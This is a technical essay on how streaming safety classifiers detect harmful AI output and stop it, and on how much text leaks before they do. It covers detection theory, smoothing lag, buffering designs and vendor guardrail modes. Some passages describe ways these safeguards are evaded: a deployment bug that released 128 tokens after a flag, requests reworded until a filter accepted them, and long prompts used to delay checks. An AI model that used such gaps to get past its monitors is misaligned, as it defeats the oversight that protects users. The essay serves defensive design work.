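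In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple procedure, now known as the cumulative-sum rule or CUSUM. It first converts each observation into a piece of evidence, the log-likelihood ratio:

evidence = ln(probability of the observation after the change / probability before it)

A word that is three times as common in harmful text as in harmless text counts as ln 3, or about +1.1. A word that is half as common counts as about −0.7. The rule adds up the evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

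new total = max(0, old total + evidence)

It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In this example the threshold is 3 and the harmful part begins at token 4:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | −0.7 | +1.1 | −0.7 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Total | 0 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

The suspicious word at token 2 does not trigger the alarm because the next word offsets it. Three suspicious words in a row trigger the alarm at token 6.

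Keeping the total from falling below zero matters when a long harmless introduction comes first. In the earlier poison example, the harmful part begins after 120 harmless tokens. Without this limit, if each of those tokens lowered the total by 0.5, the total would be −60 when the harmful part began. If each harmful token then added 0.5, it would take 120 of them just to bring the total back to zero.

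Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how fast any such rule could be. He measured false alarms by the average number of observations before one occurs, usually written γ. He measured delay by its average in the worst case, in which the change comes at the least convenient moment and after the most misleading observations. When false alarms are rare, the limit is approximately

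delay ≥ ln γ / I

Here I is the information per observation, the average evidence that each observation supplies after the change. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

In harmless text, the evidence counted from any given token has at most a 1-in-γ chance of ever reaching ln γ, so a threshold of ln γ keeps false alarms at least γ tokens apart on average. Once harmful text begins, each token adds I to the total on average, so reaching the threshold takes about ln γ / I tokens.

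Lorden showed that Page's rule comes as close to this limit as any rule can when γ is very large. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that, by Lorden's measure, no rule beats Page's at any γ. So once the evidence from each token is fixed, adding it up differently can't make detection much faster.

### The limit for generated text

With 1.2 million tokens between false alarms, ln γ is about 14. The minimum delay is 14 / 0.5 = 28 tokens if each harmful token supplies 0.5 nats of information, and 14 / 0.1 = 140 tokens if it supplies 0.1. These values are illustrative. At 0.5 nats, a typical harmful token multiplies the odds that the text is harmful by about 1.65, and at 0.1 nats by about 1.1.

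| Tokens between false alarms | Delay at 0.5 nats per token | Delay at 0.1 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 23 tokens | 117 tokens |
| 1.2 million | 28 tokens | 140 tokens |
| 12 million | 33 tokens | 163 tokens |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 5 tokens to the delay when the evidence is strong, and 23 when it is weak. How much information the classifier gets from each token matters much more, since five times as much makes detection five times as fast. A classifier should therefore detect harm that is obvious from a few words, such as a string of slurs, much sooner than a chemical procedure written in ordinary laboratory language.

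A designer with a time limit can also fix the detection delay and minimise false alarms, as Mei (2006) does in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*. Mei notes that most research instead fixes the false alarm rate and minimises the delay. Mei's approach is closer to how plant engineers work, because the process determines how much time they have.

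Take the earlier example in which the classifier has to raise its alarm within 40 tokens of the onset. Rearranging Lorden's formula gives

largest γ = e^(40 × I)

At 0.5 nats per token, the classifier would raise about one false alarm every 485 million tokens, or one in roughly 800,000 answers of 600 tokens each. At 0.1 nats, it would raise one about every 55 tokens, or roughly eleven per answer. The formula is only rough when alarms are so frequent, but the classifier clearly could not meet the limit with evidence that weak. The operator would need a better classifier or a longer hold-back.

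Even the favourable result is only for the average delay, and detection will take longer for some answers. An operator who wants nearly every alarm within 40 tokens needs to aim for an average well below 40.

Text also violates the formula's assumptions that observations are independent and that their exact likelihoods before and after the change are known. Neighbouring words depend heavily on each other, and a classifier learns its scores from examples, so the scores only approximate the likelihood ratio. As a result, the real delay is usually longer than the formula predicts.

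The detection delay can be shorter than in Lorden's worst case, where nothing before the onset of harmful text signals that it is coming. A classifier that has processed a dangerous prompt already has some evidence when the answer begins.

### Measured delays for invented facts

Itkin applied this theory to a related problem, detecting the token at which a language model starts making things up. The test used 2,700 model answers in which people had marked any invented passages, and 943 contained at least one. Each detector received 33 measurements per token, including the probability the model had assigned to that token. Itkin set every detector to raise one false alarm per 100 tokens on average.

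The measurements carried about 3.5 nats of information per token, which implies a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector caught only 24% of the harmful passages and took 11.5 tokens to detect those. If every missed passage counts as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens across the detectors Itkin compared on this measure.

Most of the gap came from the detector's score, which compressed the 33 measurements into one number and kept only 0.78 nats of information per token. This raises the minimum delay to 5.9 tokens, and the detector took about twice as long. The usual formula underestimated the delay because it treats the scores of neighbouring tokens as independent, when they were in fact very similar. The standard correction for this similarity predicted a delay of about 126 tokens, far longer than the actual delay.

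Itkin also tested what makes a detector faster. A simple classifier that judged each token separately took 30.8 tokens. A more flexible one, which also judged tokens separately, took 17.9. Adding up its scores with Page's rule saved another 4.5, so improving the judgement of each token saved nearly three times as many tokens (12.9) as accumulating the judgements. Rescaling the scores did not change the information they carried, and measuring whether the model gave consistent answers did not help either.

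These figures do not carry over directly to harmful text. The invented passages averaged only about 11 tokens, so the evidence often ended before a detector could react. Harmful instructions are usually longer, which should make them easier to catch. But one false alarm per 100 tokens is 12,000 times the rate allowed for the commercial service in the earlier example. With 0.78 nats per token and 1.2 million tokens between false alarms, the formula gives a delay of at least 18 tokens.

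### The lag from smoothing

Few streaming classifiers use Page's rule itself. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores with a running average instead, and the lag this causes is easy to calculate.

The system updates the average after every token:

new average = (1 − w) × old average + w × newest score

The weight w determines how quickly the average forgets. A common way to match an average over 16 tokens is w = 2 / (16 + 1), or about 0.118. Suppose the scores are logits that jump from −4 to +4 at the onset and stay there. After n harmful tokens, the average is

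4 − 8 × 0.882ⁿ

A threshold of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. With that threshold, the alarm comes when 0.882ⁿ falls below 0.25, where n is the number of harmful tokens so far. This happens at the 12th harmful token, even though the score was correct from the first.

The lag depends on the threshold and on how the designer converts 16 tokens into a weight. The Alibaba team behind *PGuard* (2026), a classifier that works from the writing model's own activations, defines the weight of its running averages as 1 − e^(−1/length). For a length of 16 this gives about 0.061, roughly half the weight in the example. If a designer smoothed the scores with that weight, the lag would almost double:

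| Threshold | Plain average of 16 tokens | Running average, w = 0.118 | Running average, w = 0.061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (probability 50%) | 8 tokens | 6 tokens | 12 tokens |
| 2 (88%) | 12 tokens | 12 tokens | 23 tokens |
| 3 (95%) | 14 tokens | 17 tokens | 34 tokens |

Two systems described as averaging over 16 tokens can differ in detection lag by 11 tokens at the same threshold. *PGuard* reduces this lag by giving its classifier the newest activations alongside the averages.

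Real scores seldom jump so cleanly. If they rose only to +2.5, the running average with w = 0.118 would need 21 tokens to reach the threshold of 2. If they rose to +1.9, the average would never reach it, however long the harmful text went on. A cumulative sum that counted each of these scores as modest evidence of harm would eventually raise the alarm, because it keeps earlier evidence at full weight while the running average gives it less weight with each new token.

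*PGuard* also has a setting that saves computing time by reporting a score only once every few tokens. The paper justifies this by noting that risks usually show in phrases or passages rather than single tokens. If the system reports every eighth token, the score may pass the threshold just after one report and go unnoticed for seven more tokens. A designer has to add all seven to the worst-case delay, just as a plant engineer counts the full interval between a safety system's self-checks.

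### Waiting for several harmful tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor raises an alarm only after it has labelled k tokens harmful. Increasing k from 1 to 10 made its alarms more reliable, but the monitor missed more harmful answers.

About 44% of the answers in the dataset Li and colleagues used are harmful. At k = 1, 84% of the alarms were correct, which, given that share, means the monitor wrongly stopped about 15% of the harmless answers. At k = 10 it wrongly stopped about 1.5%, which is still about 30 times the flag rate of Anthropic's system. If only one answer in a thousand were harmful, about 94% of the alarms at k = 10 would be false.

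The training labels give an estimate of the extra wait. Roughly 71% of the words in harmful sentences are labeled "harmful". A monitor that reproduced these labels exactly would reach its tenth harmful token about 14 tokens into an unbroken harmful passage. Many harmful answers mix harmful and harmless sentences, and at the average density of harmful tokens in those answers, the tenth would come after about 30 tokens.

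Unlike the total in Page's rule, this count never falls when harmless tokens arrive. If the monitor mislabels one harmless token in 500, a 600-token answer gets about one false label, too few to stop it at k = 10. A 5,000-token program gets about ten, which is enough to stop it. Under Page's rule, the total would have returned to zero between such isolated mistakes.

### A cheap score and an accurate check

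All these methods are designed for systems in which an alarm ends the answer. If an alarm only triggers a second, more accurate classifier, a false alarm uses some computing time and the user may not notice. The first classifier can then have a much lower threshold and react sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues use this arrangement for text. Their probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. If each answer is 600 tokens long, the probe raises one alarm per 11,000 tokens or so, compared with one per 1.2 million for the two together. Allowing the probe this higher alarm rate lowers the natural logarithm of the number of tokens per alarm from 14 to 9.3, so at 0.5 nats per token its minimum delay falls from 28 tokens to 19. The total delay may fall by less, because the larger classifier also needs enough evidence before it can confirm the alarm.

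The most detailed measurements of such an arrangement come from streamed video. Cao and colleagues compared safeguards on 374 unsafe requests and 225 harmless ones, using a generator that makes clips of 81 frames, about five seconds long. The generator produces each clip in seven chunks and normally shows each chunk as soon as it is ready.

They define exposure by adding up the harmful frames in every chunk from the onset to the last one shown:

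exposure = h(onset) + … + h(last chunk shown)

Here h is the number of harmful frames in a chunk. Exposure is zero if the safeguard acts at or before the onset, because the safeguard withholds the chunk that triggered it. If the safeguard never acts, exposure includes all the harmful frames in the rest of the clip.

The safeguard has two stages. A small model, the guard, scores each chunk of video from the generator's internal activations before the frames exist. This adds 1.8 milliseconds to the 1.87 seconds it takes to generate each chunk. If the score passes a threshold, the system holds the chunk back while a video language model, the verifier, examines the frames. The verifier then either releases the chunk or stops the clip.

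| Safeguard | Average exposure per unsafe clip | Frames checked per harmless clip | Harmless clips stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 frames | 0 | 0% |
| Verifier on random chunks | 37.20 frames | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| Guard alone | 6.61 frames | 0 | 4.4% |
| Guard, then verifier | 2.35 frames | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| Verifier on every chunk | 0.91 frames | 80.1 | 1.8% |

Using the guard to choose which chunks to verify removed 95% of the exposure with about a fifteenth of the verification needed to check everything. A similar amount of verification on random chunks removed only about a fifth of the exposure, so most of the benefit came from the guard's choice of chunks. When the verifier could check about 40 frames per harmless clip, the combined system matched full verification's 0.91 frames of exposure with half as much verification.

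Exposure varied widely around the average of 2.35 frames. The combined system kept it at zero for 81% of the unsafe requests. The other 19% therefore averaged about 12 frames, or three quarters of a second of harmful video, and a safety limit has to cover those clips.

The researchers used five automatic tests to determine which frames counted as harmful. One test used the same video model as the verifier, which could have made the results look better than they were, so the researchers also asked 50 people to judge a sample without knowing the tests' results. Based on the human labels for 70 complete clips, exposure was 48.6 frames without a safeguard, 3.1 with the combined system and 1.2 with full verification.

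The unsafe requests in the main test were also easy to recognise. A filter that read only the request blocked 366 of the 374, and the other eight produced no harmful video, so this simpler safeguard prevented all exposure. The guard becomes useful when the request looks harmless. The researchers had a model reword the blocked requests until the filter accepted them, which worked for 154. Average exposure on those was 14.93 frames without a safeguard and 2.59 with the combined system.

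### Setting the threshold from harmless examples

Cao and colleagues set the guard's threshold directly from examples, using a conformal method. They did not rely on the theory of change detection for this because it assumes known probabilities.

The method takes n harmless clips and records the highest score in each. It sorts these n scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

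as the threshold, where α is the tolerated share of harmless clips that reach it. With 112 clips and α = 5%, this is 113 × 0.95 = 107.35, so the threshold is the 108th score. If future harmless clips resemble the examples, the chance that a new one reaches the threshold is at most 5%.

The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, so the result for one particular set can be worse. In the test, with α = 1%, 3.5% of new harmless clips crossed the guard's threshold. In the combined system this only led to some extra checks, and the verifier cleared all those clips.

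This method suits text well because it uses the highest score in a whole answer, which accounts for the hundreds of chances to be wrong and for the similarity between neighbouring scores. A false-alarm rate of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 harmless answers, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. An operator would need many more to prevent one unlucky sample from distorting the figure.

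The guarantee also no longer holds if the traffic changes, for example if users begin to ask for much longer answers. It covers only harmless text, so it doesn't limit how late the alarm comes in a harmful answer or ensure that it comes at all.

### When adding up evidence helps

In the combined system, a cumulative sum did not beat a memoryless test, which looks only at the newest chunk, although Page's and Lorden's results suggest that it should. The two were nearly tied, with 2.35 frames of exposure for the memoryless test and 2.43 for the cumulative sum. On clips three times as long, the memoryless test did somewhat better, with 8.78 frames against 10.01.

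When the guard had to stop clips on its own, the result depended on the false alarms allowed:

| Arrangement | Memoryless test | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| Guard, then verifier | 2.35 frames | 2.43 frames |
| Guard alone, 5% of harmless clips stopped | 6.61 frames | 6.09 frames |
| Guard alone, 1% of harmless clips stopped | 18.82 frames | 11.61 frames |

Only the difference in the last row is clearly larger than chance would produce. Cao and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that a harmful scene in a video usually starts abruptly and continues, so the first harmful chunk gets a high score. With a verifier behind it, the guard can use a threshold low enough for that first chunk to exceed, and adding the scores of later chunks doesn't help. Without a verifier, the threshold has to be high, and the combined scores of several moderately suspicious chunks can reach it when no single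 score would.

A memoryless test is less likely to outperform one that accumulates evidence when a classifier scores text token by token, because a token may be half a word, whereas a video chunk contains up to 12 frames. A test on each complete sentence would be closer to the video case. In the tests of *PGuard*, the versions that carried a memory from token to token detected harmful answers better than the version that judged each position separately. Accumulation also helped in the video study when false alarms had to be very rare, as they must be for a streaming classifier that stops answers on its own.

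The video guard also reacted late in one test where the request changed from harmless to harmful partway through the clip. The guard and verifier together reduced average exposure only from 10.93 frames to 6.63, while running the verifier on every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The generator's internal memory still contained the harmless opening, so the picture changed before the guard's score did. An answer that turns harmful after a long harmless introduction might delay a probe on a language model's activations in the same way.

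The two-stage design should carry over to text, but the verifier has much less time. It needs 322 milliseconds to check a video chunk, well under the 1.87 seconds the generator takes to produce one. A language model that writes 80 tokens a second produces about 26 tokens in that time, and they all reach the user unless the system holds them back.

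## Stopping the text or holding it back

After a classifier gives a high score, the server still has to stop sending text, and in some systems a second classifier has to agree first. The model keeps generating text during these steps. An operator can speed them up or hold text back from the user while they run.

### From a high score to the last token

A probe on the writing model's activations scores text almost immediately. The probe in the *SingProbe Technical Report* runs inside the same software as the model and adds less than 0.5% to the serving time. At 80 tokens a second, each token takes 12.5 milliseconds, so the probe adds at most about 0.06 milliseconds per token.

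A separate classifier takes longer, and it may not score each token as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier scores tokens in batches while the model writes. The paper does not give the batch size. If it were ten tokens, and the first token in a batch pushed the score over the threshold, the model would write nine more before the classifier started scoring that batch.

Text that has left the server will still reach the user, but its travel time doesn't increase the exposure. Suppose the alarm comes at token 150, the server stops sending at token 160, and text takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. When the alarm comes, the user has received 146 tokens and four are on their way. The last token, 160, arrives 50 milliseconds after the server stops. A user with a slower connection would receive the same 160 tokens a little later. Network delay increases the exposure only when it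 delays the stop command, for example if the classifier and the server that sends the text are in different data centres.

A chat window that reveals words gradually to make the text look smoother does not hold the text back, because the words it has not yet shown are already on the user's device.

The table below adds up the steps for an imaginary service that sends text before checking it and uses two classifiers. Two of the times come from published figures. Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard's classifier takes an average of 36 milliseconds per check, and Microsoft tells customers of its AI platform to expect roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds for each point where a guardrail checks text. The token counts are rounded up.

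| Step | Time | Tokens at 80 per second | Tokens at 436 per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A batch of ten tokens fills up | Depends on the model | 9 | 9 | Assumed |
| The first classifier scores the batch | 36 ms | 3 | 16 | Measured (SentGuard) |
| The second classifier checks the exchange | 100 ms | 8 | 44 | Documented (Microsoft) |
| The stop command reaches the server | 20 ms | 2 | 9 | Assumed |
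| The last text travels to the user | 50 ms | 0 | 0 | Assumed |
| Total | | 22 | 78 | |

These tokens add to the harmful text that the classifier needs before it can recognise the harm. If it needs 30 tokens, the exposure is 52 tokens on the slower model and 108 on the faster one.

Strictly, the stopping delay includes only the stop command, because the final alarm comes after the second classifier's check. A designer can divide the steps differently as long as they count each one exactly once.

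The budget is optimistic because SentGuard's figure is an average and Microsoft's is approximate, while a safety limit must use the longest time each step can take. If an overloaded classifier took a full second, that step alone would let out 80 tokens on the slower model. The budget still shows where a designer could save time. On the faster model, the second classifier accounts for more than half of the total. Cutting the batch from ten tokens to five would save only five tokens.

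### Waiting for a second classifier

In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier made from the model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives a logit of +3, which alone would mean a 95% probability of harm, and the larger classifier gives −5. The final logit is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, which lowers the estimated probability of harm to about 35%.

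The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged only 0.05%, so the system let the answer continue after roughly 99 of every 100 escalations.

The paper does not specify whether text keeps flowing to the user while the larger classifier works. If it does, every escalation of a harmful answer adds to the exposure. If the system pauses the text instead, harmless answers that are escalated stall briefly. With a check of 100 milliseconds, about one answer in 18 would stall for that long, which few users would notice. Cao and colleagues' video safeguard pauses this way, and there seems to be little reason for a text service not to do the same.

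Letting the text continue during the check would be especially risky in long conversations. The larger classifier receives an exchange only after the probe escalates it, so it may have to read the whole conversation before it can give a score. If it reads 20,000 tokens a second (an assumed figure), a 20,000-token prompt takes one second, during which the model writes another 80 tokens. An attacker could extend this delay by writing a longer prompt. If the text were paused during the check, a longer prompt would only make the attacker wait longer.

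An operator can also start the more compute-intensive check earlier. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes a fast first classifier that determines whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines only the biology-related content. The topic is often clear from the prompt, so the second classifier could already be running when the harmful part begins, but it must also check every harmless biology question. Anthropic's probe screens for signs of a jailbreak, which are rarer but may appear later.

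### The stop that came 128 tokens late

During Anthropic's bug bounty, an error in the deployment software let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer. One participant's report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues found that the result came from this error, not from a weakness in the classifier.

At 80 tokens a second, 128 tokens is 1.6 seconds of text, or about 96 words. The paper does not describe what was wrong with the software or how the participant exploited it.

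The fault could look like a universal jailbreak because it doesn't depend on the question. Every alarm releases the same extra text, so a participant who finds the fault can use it on the whole list of questions. Tricks that fool a classifier, by contrast, tend to work on only some questions, as they did in the bug bounty.

The extra text alone would probably not have been enough for a typical answer to pass. In the earlier example, the rubric had 12 topics, an answer needed five to pass, and each topic took about 60 tokens, so 128 tokens would cover about two topics. But the participant also had whatever the model wrote before the alarm, and could have asked for a terse answer or requested the next part after each interruption. Three leaks of 128 tokens on different parts of the same question would cover about six topics.

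A plant engineer would call this a failure of the final element. The sensor and the logic solver worked, as if the pressure instruments on the distillation column had given the signal but the valves had stayed open for a while. A better classifier would raise the alarm sooner, but 128 more tokens would still follow. If the tolerable exposure were 20 tokens, this safeguard would fail on every answer with at least 20 tokens of harmful text left after the alarm, even with a perfect classifier.

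Most tests of classifiers could not have found the fault, because they run the classifier on saved answers and count how many it flags. No text is streamed, so nothing has to be stopped. Running a classifier in the background on real traffic could not find it either, because a background classifier never has to halt an answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% flag rate this way, which is a sensible way to count false alarms. Their separate trials with human attackers did test the whole system.

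The fault also affects how to read the main result of the bug bounty. Sharma and colleagues conclude that no participant found a universal jailbreak, which is a fair statement about the classifiers. But the participants were attacking a complete service. For a while, that service released text that its own classifier had judged harmful, which a real attacker could have used no matter which component was at fault.

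In later work, Cunningham and colleagues report that infrastructure bugs of this kind can act as effective jailbreaks, and they call for end-to-end tests across every implementation. One simple test would be to have the classifier flag a harmless marker phrase, make the model write that phrase in the middle of a long answer, and count the tokens that reach the user's device after it. An operator could run this test after every software update and on the fastest model in service, much as a plant periodically closes a valve to check that it still moves.

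### Sending text before or after the check

A release-first system sends text to the user immediately and checks it afterwards or at the same time. A check-first system holds each piece of text until the classifier approves it.

As the poison example showed, checking text before sending it removes the stopping delay but leaves most of the detection delay. Suppose the harmful part again begins after token 120, the classifier needs 30 harmful tokens to recognise it, and the system checks ten tokens at a time. The classifier approves tokens 121 to 140 because it does not yet have enough evidence, then flags tokens 141 to 150. The system withholds those ten tokens, but the user already has the 20 harmful tokens before them.

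A longer hold-back covers both delays. The system could release each piece only after the next two have also passed:

| Design | Last token the user receives | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Release first, with a stopping delay of 20 tokens | 170 | 50 tokens |
| Check each piece of ten tokens first | 140 | 20 tokens |
| Release a piece after the next two have passed | 120 | None |

Larger pieces solve the same problem only when the harmful part begins early enough in a piece for the classifier to recognise it. If the system checked 200 tokens at a time, the first piece would contain 80 harmful tokens, the classifier would recognise them, and nothing harmful would reach the user. But if the harmful part began 29 tokens before the end of a piece, the classifier would approve the piece and the user would receive all 29.

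With pieces of ten tokens, the system releases 20 to 29 harmful tokens, depending on where the harmful part begins. With pieces of 200 tokens, it usually releases none, but the worst case is still 29. Larger pieces therefore reduce the average exposure but not the worst case, which is what a safety limit depends on. To bring the worst case to zero, the system has to hold back another 29 tokens, whatever the piece size.

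At 80 tokens a second, holding back 20 more tokens delays the start of the answer by a quarter of a second, and text then arrives as fast as before. Some models already spend minutes reasoning before they answer, and their users would hardly notice another quarter of a second. The wait grows with the detection delay, however, and covering a delay of 200 tokens would take two and a half seconds. No fixed hold-back helps if a harmful answer never triggers an alarm.

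The two designs also fail differently. If the classifier crashes or slows down in a check-first system, the text stops or arrives late, so users notice and complain. In a release-first system, the text keeps coming unchecked and everything looks normal. The check-first system is like the valves plant engineers prefer, which a spring closes when the power fails.

### SentGuard's waiting buffer

SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, checks text before release without making the model pause for each check, which would slow the response. While the model writes one sentence, the classifier checks the answer up to the end of the previous sentence, and the user sees the text that the classifier has already approved. Unapproved text waits in a buffer on the server.

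The researchers estimated the delay by replaying saved answers at different speeds. The answers averaged 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces of about ten tokens, and a check took 36 milliseconds.

| Arrangement | Checks that add waiting time | Total delay added |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the finished answer | 1 | 36 ms |
| Model stops writing during each check | 16 | 576 ms |
| Model keeps writing during each check | 1 | 36 ms |

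In the last arrangement, only the check of the final piece adds delay, because the model keeps writing during the earlier checks. The total time is the same as with a single check at the end, but the user can start reading much sooner. At 80 tokens a second, the first piece takes 125 milliseconds to write and 36 to check, so text appears after about 0.16 seconds. With a single check at the end, the user would see nothing for two seconds.

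This works as long as the model takes longer to write a piece than the classifier takes to check it. At 160 tokens a second, the model writes ten tokens in 62.5 milliseconds, which leaves the classifier plenty of time. At 320 tokens a second, it writes them in about 31 milliseconds, so the classifier falls roughly 5 milliseconds further behind with every piece, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

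The break-even point is ten tokens per 36 milliseconds, or about 278 tokens a second. Text from a faster model would reach the user at that speed. If a model generates 436 tokens a second, a 5,000-token program would take about 18 seconds to arrive instead of 11.5. The delay might annoy a programmer, but the text would still arrive much faster than anyone reads. The backlog stays on the server, where it can do no harm.

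The replay did not include real users, network delays or other work competing for the same computer. The answers were also short. The average harmful answer in Li and colleagues' collection was more than three times as long, and a classifier may need more time to check a longer text. SentGuard divides answers at punctuation marks, so text without ordinary sentences, such as a long table or a block of code, could produce very large pieces and long pauses.

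SentGuard catches 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, so, like any check-first system, it sometimes approves a harmful sentence before it flags the answer. It can also label a text "uncertain", and the operator decides whether to stop the answer there or release the uncertain sentence and keep checking. Holding that sentence until the classifier has checked the next one would be a reasonable compromise, since it would delay the user by only one sentence.

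### Streaming modes in commercial services

Developers can choose whether to check text before or after releasing it in Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models; Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud company, AWS; and NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA software package that developers add to their own products.

| Service | Default when streaming with checks | Amount of text per check |
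|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Check first | Not stated for the default; alarm within about 1,000 characters if text goes out first |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Check first | Not stated in general; 50 characters for agents |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Release first | 200 tokens, plus 50 tokens of earlier text |

By default, Azure holds text in a buffer and sends each piece once its filters approve it. Developers can instead choose an "Asynchronous Filter", which sends every token immediately. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the alarm then arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. That is roughly 250 tokens, or about three seconds of text at 80 tokens a second. The filters raise no alarm for harmful content they fail to recognise.

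In an example in Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model starts to write them. The filter's first verdict on the answer covers characters 65 to 1,056, and the stream ends there because the text is under copyright. Such verdicts apply only to text that the service has already sent, so the user received almost 1,000 characters before the stream stopped.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the asynchronous mode as a preview for customers with special approval, while the newer *Content streaming* opens it to all customers. Microsoft recommends the default mode for products such as customer chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal tools and creative writing. The newer page also warns that harmful content may appear briefly and describes this as expected behaviour. *Configure content filters*, Microsoft's set-up guide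 for the older version of its portal, mentions only that the streaming option reduces latency.

Some developers will choose the faster mode without thinking about safety. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, covers complaints that Azure's text arrives slowly and in big chunks. It lists a fix reported by users, which is to switch the filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". This speeds up the text, but the text is no longer held back until it has been checked. Smaller chunks might have fixed the problem without releasing unchecked text.

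Bedrock offers a similar choice. Its default synchronous mode scans one or more pieces of the answer before sending them. Asynchronous mode sends pieces immediately, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that they may contain inappropriate content until the scan finishes. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters between checks, or about 12 tokens, which is close to the size of SentGuard's pieces. Developers can increase the interval to run fewer checks.

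NVIDIA's software streams text through its output checks only if a developer turns this on. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that, by default, the user then receives each 200-token chunk before the check runs, and a failed check ends the stream with an error message. If a chunk is harmful from its first token, the user receives all 200 tokens. If the classifier needs 30 harmful tokens to detect the harm, and the harmful part begins 29 tokens before the end of a chunk, the user receives those 29 tokens and the whole next chunk, or 229 tokens.

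The default setting can therefore let out more text than the fault in Anthropic's bug bounty did. The two systems have different purposes. A company that uses NVIDIA's software to keep a shopping assistant polite may not mind this, but a developer who wants to block weapons instructions should not use the default.

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* is inconsistent on this point. It says that checking in chunks ensures partial outputs "don't expose unsafe content", but it also warns that objectionable text "might have already been sent to the user". The warning is correct for the release-first setting, which the article uses in its example.

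Developers can reduce the exposure by using smaller chunks. NVIDIA gives a low-latency example with 50 tokens per chunk and 20 tokens of earlier text. With less context, though, the classifier may miss harm that builds up slowly. For maximum safety, NVIDIA suggests using chunks of 300 tokens and checking each one before showing it to the user. At 80 tokens a second, the user waits almost four seconds for the first words and receives the rest in bursts. SentGuard's results suggest that a fast classifier could check far smaller chunks before they are shown, with a much shorter wait.

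Checking first also works only if the filter runs. Microsoft advises developers to look for an error entry in the filter results, which means the content filters did not run. Evidently, some answers can arrive unfiltered, and the developer's software has to detect and withhold them.

### Deleting text that the user has received

Providers that release text before checking it expect someone else to deal with any harmful text already released. Microsoft tells developers to redact content that is already on the screen when the classifier flags it. NVIDIA leaves this to the "caller", the software that requested the answer.

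In a process plant, a safety function must bring the process to a safe state, where the danger has passed and does not return by itself. Deleting text from a screen does not achieve this, because the user can still act on what they have read or saved.

Deleting text after it has been sent is even less useful against someone who wants the harmful text. Anyone who reaches a model through a programming interface can write the software that receives the stream, and that software can save every token and ignore the request to delete them. Deletion then depends on the attacker's cooperation. Even in an ordinary chat window, a user with some technical skill can record the messages as they arrive.

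Deletion helps people who never wanted to see the text. At 80 tokens a second, 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, appear in about three seconds. A person who reads four words a second gets through about 12 of those words in that time, so a quick deletion spares them most of an abusive or disturbing passage. This limits the damage, but an operator should not count it as preventing disclosure.

The operator should also delete the text from the conversation stored on its servers. Otherwise, the model may read its unfinished answer on the next request and continue from where it stopped.

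Some protections cannot work once the text has reached the user. Bedrock can normally replace personal details in an answer with a placeholder, but AWS does not support this in asynchronous mode, where a phone number may reach the user before it can be masked. Microsoft promises to defend customers against certain copyright claims over what its models write, but warns that the promise may not cover content flagged only after release.

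Developers who use Azure's asynchronous mode can still hold text back themselves. Along with the text, the service regularly sends a check offset, a number that marks how far the filters have checked. A developer's server can pass on only the text before that point, minus an extra margin to cover the detection delay. This has to happen on the server because text held in the user's browser has already been disclosed.

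## Measurements of how early harmful answers are stopped

An operator who holds text back needs to know how far the alarm lags behind the first harmful words, because the hold-back must be at least as long as that lag. Sharma and colleagues cut answers off at the alarm and examined the text a user would have received. Most other researchers have recorded how far into an answer the alarm came, which is easier to measure but is a much weaker indication of whether the alarm prevented any harm.

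### Grading the text before the alarm

Sharma and colleagues ran the output classifier on complete answers in their main evaluation, so a classifier could score well even if it recognised the harm only after the user had received it. To check for this, they took 10,000 answers that a model had given to jailbreak attempts, of which their system blocked 96.70%. For each answer blocked by the output classifier, they removed everything after the token at which the classifier's score first passed the threshold. A language model compared each shortened answer with an unrestricted model's answer to the same question and judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, which is 1.17% of all attempts.

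| Result | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not blocked | 330 | 3.30% |
| Blocked, but already harmful at the alarm | 117 | 1.17% |
| Blocked in time, according to the grader | 9,553 | 95.53% |

Counting only unblocked answers as failures gives a failure rate of 3.30%. Including late stops raises it to 4.47%, about a third higher. Not every jailbreak produces a useful answer, so some of the 330 unblocked answers may have been harmless. If so, late stops make up a larger share of the real failures.

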